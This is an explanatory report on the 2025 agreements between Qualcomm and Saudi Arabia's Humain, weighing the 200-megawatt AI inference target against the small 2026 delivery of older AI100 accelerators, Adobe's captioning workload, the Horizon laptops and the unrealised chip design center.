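# Qualcomm and Humain: the 2025 agreements and the 200-megawatt plan in Saudi Arabia

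## The May 2025 memorandum and what became of its smaller promises

In May 2025 the American chip company Qualcomm and Humain, an artificial intelligence company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, signed a memorandum of understanding about AI data centers in Saudi Arabia. Such a memorandum states what the parties intend to do, and it usually binds neither of them to buy or build anything. Five months later Humain set a target of 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI equipment, starting in 2026. That target is the largest result of the relationship so far. The memorandum also covered server processors, personal devices and a chip design center, and these smaller promises have had quite different outcomes.

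### The two companies

Qualcomm had previously focused on chips for wireless connectivity and mobile devices and was now joining a worldwide move into AI chips, according to The National (2025). It had tried to get into data centers before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm confirms it is re-entering the data center CPU market*, it developed a server processor named Centriq in 2017 and canceled it in 2019. It later bought Nuvia, a startup that was designing server processors, but used Nuvia's technology in its Snapdragon chips for Windows laptops. It was evidently still interested in servers in early 2025, when it hired Sailesh Kottapalli, the former chief architect of Intel's Xeon server processors.

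Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman founded Humain in May 2025, the same month it signed the memorandum. Its money came from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1 trillion. Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which according to Fortune would make it the third-largest provider after the US and China, though this ranks a company against countries. Its business covers data centers, cloud services, AI models and applications built on those models. The models include ALLaM, a family of Arabic large language models developed with the Saudi government's data and AI authority. In the autumn of 2025, Semafor reported that the oil company Aramco would take a "significant" minority stake in Humain, and that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wanted to list the company on a stock exchange within three to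 four years.

### Some terms

Training an AI model means building it from data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, such as a question typed into a chatbot. An accelerator is a chip or card that does the arithmetic of AI faster, or with less electricity, than a general-purpose processor (CPU). A server still needs a CPU to run the operating system, feed data to the accelerators and handle tasks they do poorly. A rack is a cabinet of servers, accelerators, cooling and networking that a customer buys and installs as one unit. Qualcomm designed its newer inference accelerators, the AI200 and AI250, for sale in this form (Qualcomm, 2025).

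Data-center companies measure size in megawatts (millions of watts of electrical power) because power and cooling limit how much equipment a building can hold. Megawatts are a poor measure of computing, since a chip that does twice the work per watt doubles the output of the same 200 megawatts, and a half-empty hall can have the same rated capacity as a full one.

### What the two companies signed

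Qualcomm and Humain signed the memorandum in Riyadh during the Saudi-US Investment Forum, which coincided with an official visit by President Donald Trump. Humain (2025)'s copy of the joint release is dated 13 May 2025. Trump secured $600 billion in Saudi commitments to US companies on that tour of the Gulf, according to The Star's *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also announced deals with Humain that month.

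As Qualcomm described the memorandum, the two companies intended to:

- build data centers in Saudi Arabia for AI inference, with Qualcomm's technology, for local and international customers;
- develop and supply Qualcomm data-center CPUs and AI chips for Humain's cloud;
- increase the use of that cloud through devices with Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors, which go into phones and PCs, and its Dragonwing processors, which go into industrial and other connected equipment;
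- put ALLaM on devices with Qualcomm processors.

They also announced a plan with the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology for a Qualcomm Design Center, where engineers in the kingdom would work on semiconductors.

The wording is loose even for a memorandum. Qualcomm and Humain signed "with the intent to enter a strategic collaboration", which puts the collaboration itself in the future, and the four items are things they "intend to" do within it. In the much firmer headline, the companies are "to develop" the data centers. The release gives no price, no date and no number of chips or megawatts. It also doesn't name the CPU or accelerator products or specify who would pay for the buildings.

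The memorandum's smaller promises had no deadlines, so the fair test is only whether anything had come of each one by the end of 2026, about nineteen months later.

### How a request gets split

Most of the four items depend on what Qualcomm calls cloud-to-edge hybrid AI. In such a system, data centers (the "cloud") share the work of inference with devices close to the user (the "edge"), such as phones, laptops or factory machines.

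A lawyer at a Saudi ministry might ask her laptop, in Arabic, whether the penalty clause in a draft contract is harsher than the ministry's usual terms. A small language model on the laptop reads the draft, finds the clause and removes the names of the people and firms involved. The laptop could summarize the draft by itself, but the comparison requires thousands of old contracts and a larger model, which it doesn't have. It therefore keeps the full draft and sends only the clause, without the names, to a data center, where accelerators run the large model over the archive and return a short assessment. The laptop then puts the names back in and shows her the answer.

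Memory is the main reason for dividing the work this way. An ordinary laptop can hold a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which takes up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, but not one with 400 billion, which takes up 200 gigabytes. Qualcomm's general manager in Saudi Arabia, Mohammed Yaqoub, told the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) in November 2026 that where a task runs should depend on the response time it needs, on privacy and on cost, and stressed that local processing keeps sensitive data inside the kingdom. Software has to choose where each request runs, and in June 2026 Qualcomm (2026) and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, announced an agent for dividing work between Qualcomm-powered devices and data centers.

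The commercial appeal for Qualcomm is clear, since it sells chips for both devices and data centers. But every request that a laptop answers alone is one that Humain's data centers do not serve. The memorandum's third item, in which devices speed up the use of the cloud, makes sense only if devices create more work for the data centers than they take away. That is an assumption, though it may well prove true if people with an assistant on their laptop start asking for things they would never have asked for otherwise.

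### The data-center CPU

The trade press treated the CPU as the main news in the May 2025 memorandum. Tom's Hardware took the memorandum as confirmation that Qualcomm was returning to server processors, starting with Humain's cloud.

Qualcomm and Humain's next big joint announcement, in October 2025, did not mention a CPU. It set out a program of AI200 and AI250 racks, along with work to run ALLaM on Qualcomm's platforms (Qualcomm, 2025). The omission does not necessarily mean that they had dropped the idea, because Qualcomm had not yet unveiled a server CPU that Humain could order.

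On 24 June 2026, Qualcomm (2026) presented the C1000, a CPU under its new data-center brand, Dragonfly, and another accelerator, the AI300. It also announced an agreement to supply Meta, the owner of Facebook, with several generations of data-center CPUs. Production of the C1000 is to start in the second half of 2028. Again, the companies gave no volume or price. The Next Web's *Qualcomm lands Meta as first named customer* (2026) reports that Meta was the first customer Qualcomm named, though other buyers may exist.

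Neither company has announced that Humain has ordered a Qualcomm CPU. The best opportunity to mention an order was an interview about the partnership that Wassim Chourbaji, who runs Qualcomm's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave at the end of August 2026 at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh. In Al-Eqtisadiah's account, *Qualcomm to launch 6G in Saudi Arabia in 2029* (2026), he discussed the AI200, the AI250, plans for the AI300, a new memory technology that Qualcomm wants to bring to Humain, a Humain PC and a pair of smart glasses, but no CPU. Humain could have placed a confidential order, and Chourbaji cited nondisclosure agreements when he declined to give further targets for data-center capacity. But the processor doesn't go into production until the second half of 2028, more than three years after the memorandum, so Humain cannot be running its cloud on it yet.

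On that timetable, the C1000 cannot have been among the deployments described by Middle East AI News (2026). In an article written with the help of AI, the publication listed the C1000 as part of Qualcomm's push into data centers, then reported that the company's whole new range of AI products was already running at scale with customers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) in September that Humain was the company's first customer when it began developing its products for the data-center market. His remark is consistent with the rest of the record for the accelerators, but the first known customer for the CPUs is Meta.

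### The Horizon computers

The promises about devices have gone better, partly because work on them had already begun. At LEAP in February 2025, three months before the memorandum, Qualcomm and the Saudi government introduced the ALLaM PC, a computer that ran the Arabic model offline on a Snapdragon X Elite processor (Qualcomm, 2025). At the same event, Qualcomm opened an online "playground" where developers could try AI applications, hosted in a Saudi data center and powered by its older Cloud AI accelerators. Both the device and data-center parts of the hybrid system therefore existed on a small scale before Humain did, and the memorandum's fourth item partly described work already under way.

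Humain's first computer was the Horizon Pro, a 14-inch laptop that it showed in September 2025 at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii. Humain said that the laptop would run ALLaM locally for speed and privacy and would use the cloud for complex processing. The selling point was an AI agent that operates the computer for the user. The laptop also had a Humain button where other laptops have one for Microsoft's Copilot.

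Reports differ on which operating system the Pro runs. Middle East AI News wrote that it uses Humain's own. *Humain shows 14-inch Horizon Pro notebook with AI user interface*, a heise online report, suggests that it runs Windows with a new interface on top. The reporter attributed this choice to the immaturity of Linux on Snapdragon laptops and the amount of essential business software that still needs Windows. Humain now plans to bring its operating system to the Horizon line in 2027, which fits better with his account.

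The Horizon Pro had no announced price at its launch. In *Humain Horizon Pro PC*, Tim Danton quoted Amin as saying buyers would be "really, really surprised" by the price structure. Danton did not expect units before the following year. He and the heise reporter were both writing from Qualcomm's own event, and heise disclosed that Qualcomm had paid for its reporter's travel. It is unclear how many Horizon Pros, if any, reached customers in 2026.

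Qualcomm and Humain launched the next model, the Horizon Ultra, at LEAP on 31 August 2026 (Qualcomm, 2026). Humain had designed it over more than twelve months with Qualcomm's support. It runs Windows on the newer Snapdragon X2 Elite processor, which has 18 CPU cores. Businesses could buy it from 20 September through a sales partner, AlFalak. The launch release contains no price or sales target. More surprisingly, it does not mention ALLaM by name, though putting ALLaM on Qualcomm-powered devices was one of the four things Qualcomm and Humain had said they would do. ALLaM may still be on the machine, but Humain had made it central to its pitch for the Pro.

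In the November interview, Yaqoub described the Horizon Ultra as one end of a shared system, with Humain's Qualcomm-based data centers as the other. That is a fair account of the design, but it is unclear whether the laptop and the data centers exchange much work yet. The Horizon Ultra, a business laptop, went on sale in late September and had hardly had time to generate any.

The memorandum described ALLaM running on a "vast array of devices", but the products named so far are computers, and the smart glasses Chourbaji mentioned are still to come. For Dragonwing, Qualcomm's main industrial partner in the kingdom is Aramco. Their work includes predictive maintenance and safety on industrial sites, and is under separate agreements.

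### The chip design center

This promise had the strongest political backing. Amon called domestic chip design capabilities a major step toward Vision 2030, the Saudi government's plan to diversify its economy, and the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, spoke of a semiconductor ecosystem with world-class talent. The companies gave no location, staff size, budget or opening date. The October 2025 release covers the subject only in general language about the kingdom's semiconductor ecosystem.

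There is no public sign that the design center has opened, though it is easily confused with several other things Qualcomm has started in Riyadh under similar names. One is the AI Engineering Center at Humain, which Qualcomm (2025) announced in November 2025 to support the rollout of its data-center equipment. Engineers there help a customer install and use chips that Qualcomm has designed elsewhere, which is useful work but does not necessarily teach the host country to design chips.

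Another is "Design in Saudi Arabia with AI", a support program for startups. Qualcomm launched it in February 2025, before the memorandum, with Aramco and the Saudi research authority as partners rather than the communications ministry. It therefore does not appear to have begun as one of the training and startup initiatives that the memorandum said would accompany the design center. Its participants mostly build products that use AI. Qualcomm's *Design in Saudi Arabia with AI 2026 Shortlisted Startups* includes a company that models traffic at intersections, one that screens medical images for disease and one that processes Arabic documents.

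Qualcomm also soft-launched a new Riyadh office on 30 August 2026. When Al-Eqtisadiah asked Yaqoub in November what the office would do, he mentioned technical support, the engineering center that Qualcomm shares with Humain, research with King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, and the startup program, but not a chip design center.

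## The October 2025 target of 200 megawatts

On 27 October 2025, before Saudi Arabia's annual Future Investment Initiative conference, Qualcomm and Humain announced a capacity target for the data-center plan they had outlined in May. According to Qualcomm's release, Humain "is targeting 200 megawatts starting in 2026" of AI200 and AI250 racks, which it would use to sell inference to companies and governments in Saudi Arabia and abroad.

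### What the wording commits them to

The wording commits the companies to very little. Deployment should start in 2026, but the release contains no date for finishing it, and Humain did not announce an order for the 200 megawatts. A small installation in 2026 would be consistent with the wording even if the rest followed years later. Humain could hardly have finished in 2026 with the mix of racks it had chosen, since Qualcomm did not plan to sell the AI250 until 2027.

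Retellings can easily make the target sound firmer than it is. Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2025) says Humain "plans to deploy" 200 megawatts' worth of systems starting in 2026. A plan suggests sites and a budget, which a target doesn't require.

Qualcomm and Humain did not publish a price, the number of racks or the split between the two models. They named no sites, gave no schedule beyond the starting year and mentioned no penalty if either side missed the target. They did not say whether the 200 megawatts covers only the racks or whole data centers, including cooling.

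There may be a firmer agreement behind the release. The law firm Covington announced that it had advised Qualcomm on "the transaction" and named five lawyers who worked on it. Companies don't usually need five outside lawyers for a press release, so the two sides probably negotiated a document of some kind. But lawyers use "transaction" for many things, including framework agreements that set the terms of future orders without requiring any. The rest of Covington's notice largely repeats the release. It doesn't specify the type of contract, its value or any obligation on either party, so it is weak evidence that Humain has to buy anything.

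### The AI200 and AI250

Qualcomm unveiled the two products on the same day. Each AI200 card supports 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. Each rack uses 160 kilowatts and has direct liquid cooling, in which coolant runs through plates on the chips. Ethernet connects the racks. The AI250 was to follow a year later with a new memory design.

Qualcomm emphasized memory so heavily because of how language models produce text. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, the accelerator must read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. The reading often takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Memory capacity determines which models fit on a card and how many conversations it can keep open, because each conversation needs its own working memory. Memory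 bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, limits how fast the answer appears.

The 200-gigabyte model that was too large for an ordinary laptop fits on one AI200 card, with more than 500 gigabytes to spare. Qualcomm's product page, *AI200*, lists 56 cards per rack and a total bandwidth of 0.414 petabytes per second, or about 7.4 terabytes per second for each card. At that rate, one card takes 27 milliseconds to read the whole model, so it can write at most about 37 tokens per second for a single user. But it can use each reading to produce a token for many users at once, and the spare memory can hold their conversations. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token can run faster, though practical overheads slow all models down.

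The AI250 is supposed to relieve the bandwidth limit with near-memory computing, which places processing circuits right next to the memory to shorten the distance data travels. In October 2025, Qualcomm expected this to give more than ten times the effective bandwidth. By June 2026, Qualcomm (2026) had raised the claim to 18 times, or 133 terabytes per second per card, using a stack of memory and processing called High Bandwidth Compute. A card with that bandwidth could read the same 200-gigabyte model in 1.5 milliseconds, raising the ceiling to roughly 660 tokens per second. This is a design figure, though, and Qualcomm does not expect to send AI250 samples to customers until mid-2027. Any progress Humain makes toward the 200 megawatts before then has to come from the AI200.

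Using phone memory has drawbacks. Most competing AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is faster but more expensive per gigabyte. Wccftech pointed out that LPDDR is unproven in servers that run hot around the clock, and that it limits the racks to inference. A memory shortage in 2026 has also put pressure on LPDDR's price advantage. The shortage raised prices and was severe enough to cut phone production, and a single AI200 card holds as much memory as 64 phones with 12 gigabytes each. When an analyst asked in February 2026 whether the shortage was slowing the data-center business, Amon predicted a milder effect outside phones but gave cars as his example. The shortage has probably made the racks more expensive to build.

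### How many racks that would be

At 160 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts would power 1,250 racks if all of it reached them. But a data center also uses electricity for pumps and chillers, and loses some in converting it. If the 200 megawatts covers the whole site, and the site draws 1.3 times as much power as its racks, about 154 megawatts would reach the racks, enough for about 960. The factor of 1.3 is an assumption, as Humain has published no figure for these sites.

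Qualcomm has since lowered the AI200 rack's rating to 140 kilowatts, which changes the answer again:

| Power per rack | All 200 MW reaches the racks | Site draws 1.3 times rack power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 kW (October 2025) | 1,250 racks | about 960 racks |
| 140 kW (current AI200 page) | about 1,430 racks | about 1,100 racks |

At the current rating and 56 cards per rack, the 200-megawatt target comes to between 62,000 and 80,000 AI200 cards. The range is wide because nobody outside the two companies knows what they were measuring. One megawatt of rack power runs six or seven racks, which is a more convenient figure for judging smaller installations.

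### What the target was worth to Qualcomm

Qualcomm's shares rose on the day of the announcement to their highest price in 15 months, according to Bloomberg. The company had presented its new chips and their first customer together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to Humain.

On the earnings call of 5 November 2025, transcribed in Refinitiv's *Q4 2025 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2025), Amon described the 200 megawatts as a "target deployment". Samik Chatterjee of JPMorgan asked what it would mean for revenue. Qualcomm had previously expected data-center revenue to start ramping up in fiscal 2028, but Amon said he now expected it to become material in fiscal 2027 because of the Humain engagement and progress on the accelerator. He gave no dollar figure for the 200 megawatts and said that this was as much as he could provide at that point.

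Qualcomm's fiscal 2026 ended on 27 September 2026 (*Form 10-K*, 2026), so the revenue Amon had brought forward belongs to the twelve months after that date. This suggests that Qualcomm never expected to sell Humain a large part of the 200 megawatts in the first nine months of 2026, because revenue from those sales should have been material in fiscal 2026.

In his question, Chatterjee said he had heard that training clusters cost $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt to install. At that rate, 200 megawatts would cost $6 billion to $8 billion. This is not an estimate of Qualcomm's revenue. It is based on training clusters from established suppliers, whereas Qualcomm is trying to win customers with cheaper inference. It may also include buildings, power equipment and networking that Humain would buy from someone else. Since the target has no end date, Qualcomm would receive its share over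 an unknown number of years, and only if Humain places the orders.

Asked at the end of the call how large the business as a whole might become, Amon spoke of a potential "multi-billion-dollar revenue opportunity in a couple of years". He did not say how much of this he expected from Saudi Arabia.

### Humain's place in Qualcomm's plans in 2026

At the start of 2026, Humain was still the only data-center customer Qualcomm had announced. Amon said so on the February call (LSEG, *Q1 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call*, 2026) and added that the work was progressing well and shipments had begun. He still expected revenue to start showing in 2027.

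Qualcomm was also working on a custom chip for a customer it would not name, a hyperscaler (one of the companies that run enormous cloud data centers). Unlike the AI200, which Qualcomm designs once and offers to everyone, a custom chip is designed to the customer's requirements, and the customer usually has a use for large numbers of the chips before production begins. In April, Qualcomm (2026) reported that the project was on track for its first shipments.

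The bigger change came at Qualcomm's Investor Day on 24 June, when the company set a target of more than $15 billion in annual data-center revenue by fiscal 2029, as part of $40 billion from everything other than phones (Qualcomm, 2026). That announcement does not mention Humain. The accompanying product release lists it among more than 35 supporters, along with memory makers and server assemblers. Meta was the main customer that day, with its agreement on CPUs, and Cabili (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, had chosen the High Bandwidth Compute design. Qualcomm's shares rose by as much as 15% that Wednesday, but a wider fall in technology stocks had erased most of the gain by Friday, according to Fortune (2026).

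On the next earnings call, on 29 July, Qualcomm's chief financial officer, Akash Palkhiwala, forecast $5 billion of data-center revenue in fiscal 2027 (LSEG, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). He said the first data-center revenue would come mostly from custom-chip projects with two unnamed hyperscalers. Qualcomm already had purchase orders from them and had started producing wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut.

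Nobody on that call, including the analysts, mentioned Humain. Less than nine months earlier, Amon had cited Humain as one of two reasons for expecting revenue a year sooner. The forecast makes it very unlikely that Humain will bring in $6 billion to $8 billion in fiscal 2027, because that is more than the revenue expected from all data-center customers combined.

A 200-megawatt program could have dropped out of the presentation as larger customers arrived, even if Humain had not cut its target. In July, Amon said that many potential accelerator customers wanted to see working silicon before deciding, and that he hoped demonstrations of High Bandwidth Compute would win them over. The AI200 lacks this technology, so Qualcomm's hopes of selling accelerators to the largest buyers seem to rest more on the AI250 and its successors than on the AI200 racks that Humain could install first.

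Qualcomm needs these sales to help replace the revenue it is losing from Apple, which is switching to its own modems. In its July results, Qualcomm (2026) forecast that revenue from products other than phone chips would grow 24% in fiscal 2026 and more than 60% in fiscal 2027. On the call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein estimated the fiscal 2027 increase at about $7.5 billion, and Palkhiwala agreed that the estimate was fair. The $5 billion from data centers would provide up to two-thirds of that increase.

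On 8 September, Qualcomm (2026) announced an agreement with Amazon on several generations of custom inference chips and on optical connections for moving data around Amazon's data centers. It is unclear whether Amazon is one of the two hyperscalers from the July call.

The Amazon agreement is a useful comparison because more of its terms are public. Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented Qualcomm, disclosed that Amazon had received a warrant for up to 25 million Qualcomm shares. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case $161.26, according to NAND Research's *Qualcomm & AWS Ink Multi-Generation Deal for Custom AI Silicon*. Amazon earns this right in stages, partly by ordering and buying Qualcomm's products. If it earned the right to all the shares, it could buy a little over 2% of Qualcomm for about $4 billion.

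NAND Research also reported a ceiling of $60 billion on Amazon's purchases through 2036. Like Humain's 200 megawatts, this is not an order, and Amazon could buy far less. But Amazon has a financial incentive to keep buying, and Qualcomm has disclosed how that incentive depends on purchases, while only a target and a starting year are public for Humain.

Data centers remained central to Qualcomm's plans when it reported results on 4 November 2026. Quarterly sales of phone chips had fallen 26% from a year earlier, to $5.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). The company repeated its $5 billion data-center target for fiscal 2027 and included data-center sales in its forecast for the current quarter. Amon also reported a deal with another hyperscaler, again unnamed, for chips used in optical connections. He said a shortage of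 supply, not demand, had held the business back, according to Wheatley's *The chips are down* (2026). If the shortage extends to the AI200, Qualcomm will probably serve customers with firm purchase orders first. It is not publicly known how much of the 200 megawatts Humain has ordered.

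## What has been installed and who uses it

Humain's only publicly known shipment of data-center equipment from Qualcomm arrived in February 2026. It consisted of racks with 1,024 Cloud AI 100 accelerators, which Qualcomm unveiled in 2019, and not the AI200 or AI250 named in the 200-megawatt target. The racks' first named customer is Adobe.

### The engineering center

Qualcomm's engineers arrived in Riyadh before its racks did. In November 2025 the company announced that its AI Engineering Center would open at Humain's premises there in December. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that the center opened eight months before the end of August 2026, which means it was on schedule or a few weeks late. Neither company has published the number of engineers.

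One of the center's jobs is "model on-boarding". Most developers write and test their AI models on Nvidia's chips. To move a model to another company's accelerator, engineers have to translate it into instructions for that chip, check that its answers are still right, and tune it for speed. Few customers would do this themselves for a platform with hardly any users, so Humain needed people who could do it for them.

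In Qualcomm's October release, the 200-megawatt target consisted of AI200 and AI250 racks. The November announcement described it as capacity "based on Qualcomm advanced Cloud AI solutions", with hardware "including" those two new products, which leaves room for older chips. The new wording may just be a loose paraphrase, but it affects whether the equipment that arrived in February counts toward the target.

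### The February delivery

Ismail (2026) reported on 24 February, in *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*, that Qualcomm's AI racks had reached Humain's data center and were being installed. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the delivery in a LinkedIn post. The first phase comprised 1,024 accelerators, and Adobe was the first customer. Amon was probably referring to these racks when he told investors in February that shipments had begun.

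Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* describes the product as the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a card with 64 AI cores. It also gives the target as 200 megawatts of capacity "in 2026", but Humain had said only that deployment would start that year.

The figure of 1,024 accelerators comes from Amin, and later reports repeat it. By the end of August, Middle East AI News was describing them as already deployed. No outsider seems to have counted them, but a chief executive trying to exaggerate the delivery would probably have given a larger number.

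### Why Humain took an older chip

Ferreira called the AI100 "a pretty tough sell today" in the Tom's Hardware article *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*. Qualcomm has sold it as a drop-in card since mid-2023, but the underlying design was more than six years old when Humain received it. Ferreira's main complaint was memory. The Ultra has 128 gigabytes, a sixth of what an AI200 card supports, and reportedly runs only models with up to 32 billion parameters. Current reasoning models can have tens of times as many.

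The complaint is fair for large language models, though operators can partly work around the memory limit. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is half of the card's memory, but only 16 gigabytes at four bits. Several cards can also share a larger model, so the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would fit on two of them. But the cards then have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which slows the answer, and they have little memory left for users' conversations. An operator with AI100 cards would do better to run small models on them, which are enough for plenty of useful work.

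The simplest explanation for Humain's choice of AI100 racks is that Qualcomm had nothing newer to sell. In February, Qualcomm expected the AI200 to become available by the end of 2026, so Humain would have had to wait most of a year for it.

That does not explain why Humain didn't wait, and neither company has given a reason. Ferreira suggested that Humain took what it could get because the latest chips were on back order for months or even years. This is plausible, but 1,024 old cards would do little to relieve a real shortage of computing power. Humain more likely wanted practice. With a small installation, it and Qualcomm could connect the racks to Humain's cloud, adapt models and bring in a first customer before the expensive equipment arrived. Qualcomm already had some local experience with its older accelerators from the developer playground. The delivery also gave Humain something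 to show in the year when deployment was due to start.

### How much of the 200 megawatts this is

Reports of the delivery do not give the cards' power consumption. The Ultra is usually listed at 150 watts, so 1,024 cards would draw about 154 kilowatts, or 0.08% of the planned 200 megawatts. A single AI200 rack draws about as much as all 1,024 cards.

The answer depends on what the 1,024 refers to. Amin used the word "accelerators", which most naturally means cards. Ferreira's article has "systems" in the headline and "chips" in the text. An Ultra card carries four AI100 chips, so 1,024 chips would make only 256 cards. A "system" could be a whole server, assumed in the table to hold eight cards.

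| What the 1,024 counts | Number of cards | Power drawn by the cards | Share of 200 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, four per card | 256 | 38 kW | 0.02% |
| Cards | 1,024 | 154 kW | 0.08% |
| Servers, eight cards each | 8,192 | 1.2 MW | 0.6% |

These figures exclude the power used by the servers' own processors, fans and power supplies, and by the building's cooling. If these doubled the total, the share would be about 0.15% for 1,024 cards and 1.2% for 1,024 servers. The figure of 1,024 cards is much more likely, since 8,192 cards would have been a more impressive number to announce.

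The 1,024 Ultra cards have 131 terabytes of memory in total, about as much as three AI200 racks. The full target is 960 to 1,430 of these racks, so the first phase is 0.2% to 0.3% of the plan when measured by memory. That is higher than the earlier figure of 0.08%, but the difference is too small to matter.

The AI100 racks don't count toward the 200-megawatt target as worded in October, which consists of AI200 and AI250 racks. Humain, however, evidently treats them as phase one of the same program.

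Qualcomm's accounts support this. On the July 2026 earnings call, transcribed by LSEG, Palkhiwala said data-center revenue would start in the December quarter, although Qualcomm had shipped Humain's racks about five months before the call. Any payment from Humain was evidently too small for Qualcomm's executives to treat as the start of the business.

The August article in Middle East AI News gives 1,024 AI100 accelerators as the equipment in place. Earlier, it lists "HUMAIN's 200-megawatt inference data centre" among Qualcomm's large-scale deployments in the Gulf, so a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that Humain has built 200 megawatts.

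### Adobe's move

Qualcomm soft-launched its Riyadh office on 30 August 2026, around the time of LEAP. Saeed AlDobas, who runs AI infrastructure and cloud at Humain, attended along with Qualcomm's regional head, Wassim Chourbaji. The office had officially opened by mid-November, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

On 31 August, Humain announced that Adobe would move AI work to its Qualcomm-based infrastructure. The two companies had been working toward this since 19 November 2025, when they announced a partnership at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington (Adobe, 2025). They planned to build generative models tailored to Arab culture and Saudi heritage. Adobe would be the first global customer of Humain's data centers and intended to run part of Firefly Foundry there. Firefly Foundry is Adobe's service for building generative models trained on a client's own content. Humain and Qualcomm would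 deploy AI200 and AI250 racks to generate images and video "at scale".

The work announced in August is different. Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads onto HUMAIN* (2026) describes it as "regional AI data captioning workloads", running on Dragonfly accelerators. The announcement does not mention image or video generation, Firefly Foundry, the AI200 or the AI250.

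Captioning usually means having a model describe a picture or video in words. Given a photograph of a family breaking the Ramadan fast, it might write that six people are sitting on a carpet around a tray of dates and a brass coffee pot. A company can use the captions to make its images searchable or to train an image generator, which learns from pairs of pictures and descriptions.

Image generation is the reverse of captioning. The user types a description, and a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture appears. Speed matters because someone is normally waiting for the result. Captioning can usually work through a backlog overnight, so a few extra seconds per photograph don't matter, and it is a sensible first job for old, less powerful accelerators.

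The captioning may also be the first stage of the original plan, since training a model to depict a Saudi wedding accurately requires many pictures of Saudi weddings with accurate descriptions. But neither Adobe nor Humain has linked the captioning to Firefly Foundry, and Adobe could just as well be using it to organize its regional image library. The plan to generate images and video on AI200 and AI250 racks may still go ahead once Humain has them.

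It is also unclear which accelerators Adobe uses, because Dragonfly is a brand, not a model. According to *Qualcomm advances complete AI infrastructure platform as agentic AI reshapes competition* (Chen, 2026), Qualcomm launched the product line in June 2026. That was four months after Humain received its AI100 racks. Either Qualcomm now applies the new name to the old cards, or Adobe's work runs on newer ones that nobody has announced. The first is much more likely, because Chourbaji still described the AI200 at Humain as a future step on the day of the Adobe announcement.

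Humain and Qualcomm gave no contract value, number of accelerators or volume of work. The August release is also unclear about timing, since Adobe "becomes" the first global software company to move AI work to Humain in the headline but "will become" the first in the text. By November, Qualcomm's Saudi general manager, Mohammed Yaqoub, told Al-Eqtisadiah that Adobe had recently become the first, which suggests that the move has at least partly happened. Luc Dammann, an Adobe executive, endorsed the move in the August release, so the news does not come only from the two companies selling the service. The release was the third time in nine months that Humain had presented Adobe as its first customer, after the partnership the previous November and Amin's post in February.

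### Other users

Adobe may not be the only customer. In his interview at LEAP, which Al-Eqtisadiah took from Asharq Business with Bloomberg, Chourbaji said, "We have started running several workloads." These included international and Saudi work, but he named no customer except Adobe.

In the same interview he said that Adobe would become the first international customer to run work in the data center, which seems to conflict with his remark that international work was already running there. Perhaps Adobe had started before the official announcement, or the other international users were running trials and did not count as customers. The Saudi work could come from ministries, companies or Humain itself, which has its own Arabic models. "Several workloads" could mean a busy data center or three pilot projects. The total cannot be large, because the workloads share 1,024 cards.

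Nondisclosure agreements kept Chourbaji from giving further capacity targets. Such agreements are normal between a chip supplier and its customer, and the withheld information could be good news or bad. He also did not say what share of Humain's total computing capacity Qualcomm hopes to supply. He said Humain is building with several types of chip. AMD accelerators were already serving Humain's customers by early September, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

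Qualcomm therefore has to compete for each new job inside Humain's data centers. Chourbaji said it would do so with its hardware and an open software package that can run inference on different companies' chips. In July Qualcomm completed its purchase of Modular, which makes such software. If the software works well, Humain could move a model to Qualcomm's racks with much less engineering, but it could also move the model away just as easily. This is a risk for Qualcomm because its installed chips are the oldest in the building.

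### Where the AI200 stands

In July, Amon listed AI accelerators among the products due in fiscal 2027, which began at the end of September 2026. A month after Amon's statement, Chourbaji said at LEAP that Qualcomm would expand Humain's capacity as the AI200 and AI250 came into operation.

On 17 November, Qualcomm and the American cloud company Cirrascale announced that "select customers" could now evaluate the AI200 on Cirrascale's cloud (WebWire, *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*). These customers can run their own models on it, measure speed and cost, build trial applications, and then move on to regular service for real users. The two companies also scheduled a demonstration at a supercomputing conference in Chicago that week.

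This shows that the AI200 works well enough for Qualcomm to let outsiders test it, but not that Qualcomm can deliver hundreds of racks. The release gives no price, number of racks or date for general sale, and it does not mention Humain. Customers normally evaluate new hardware before ordering much of it, so an accelerator still open only to selected testers in mid-November is unlikely to fill a large data center by the end of December.

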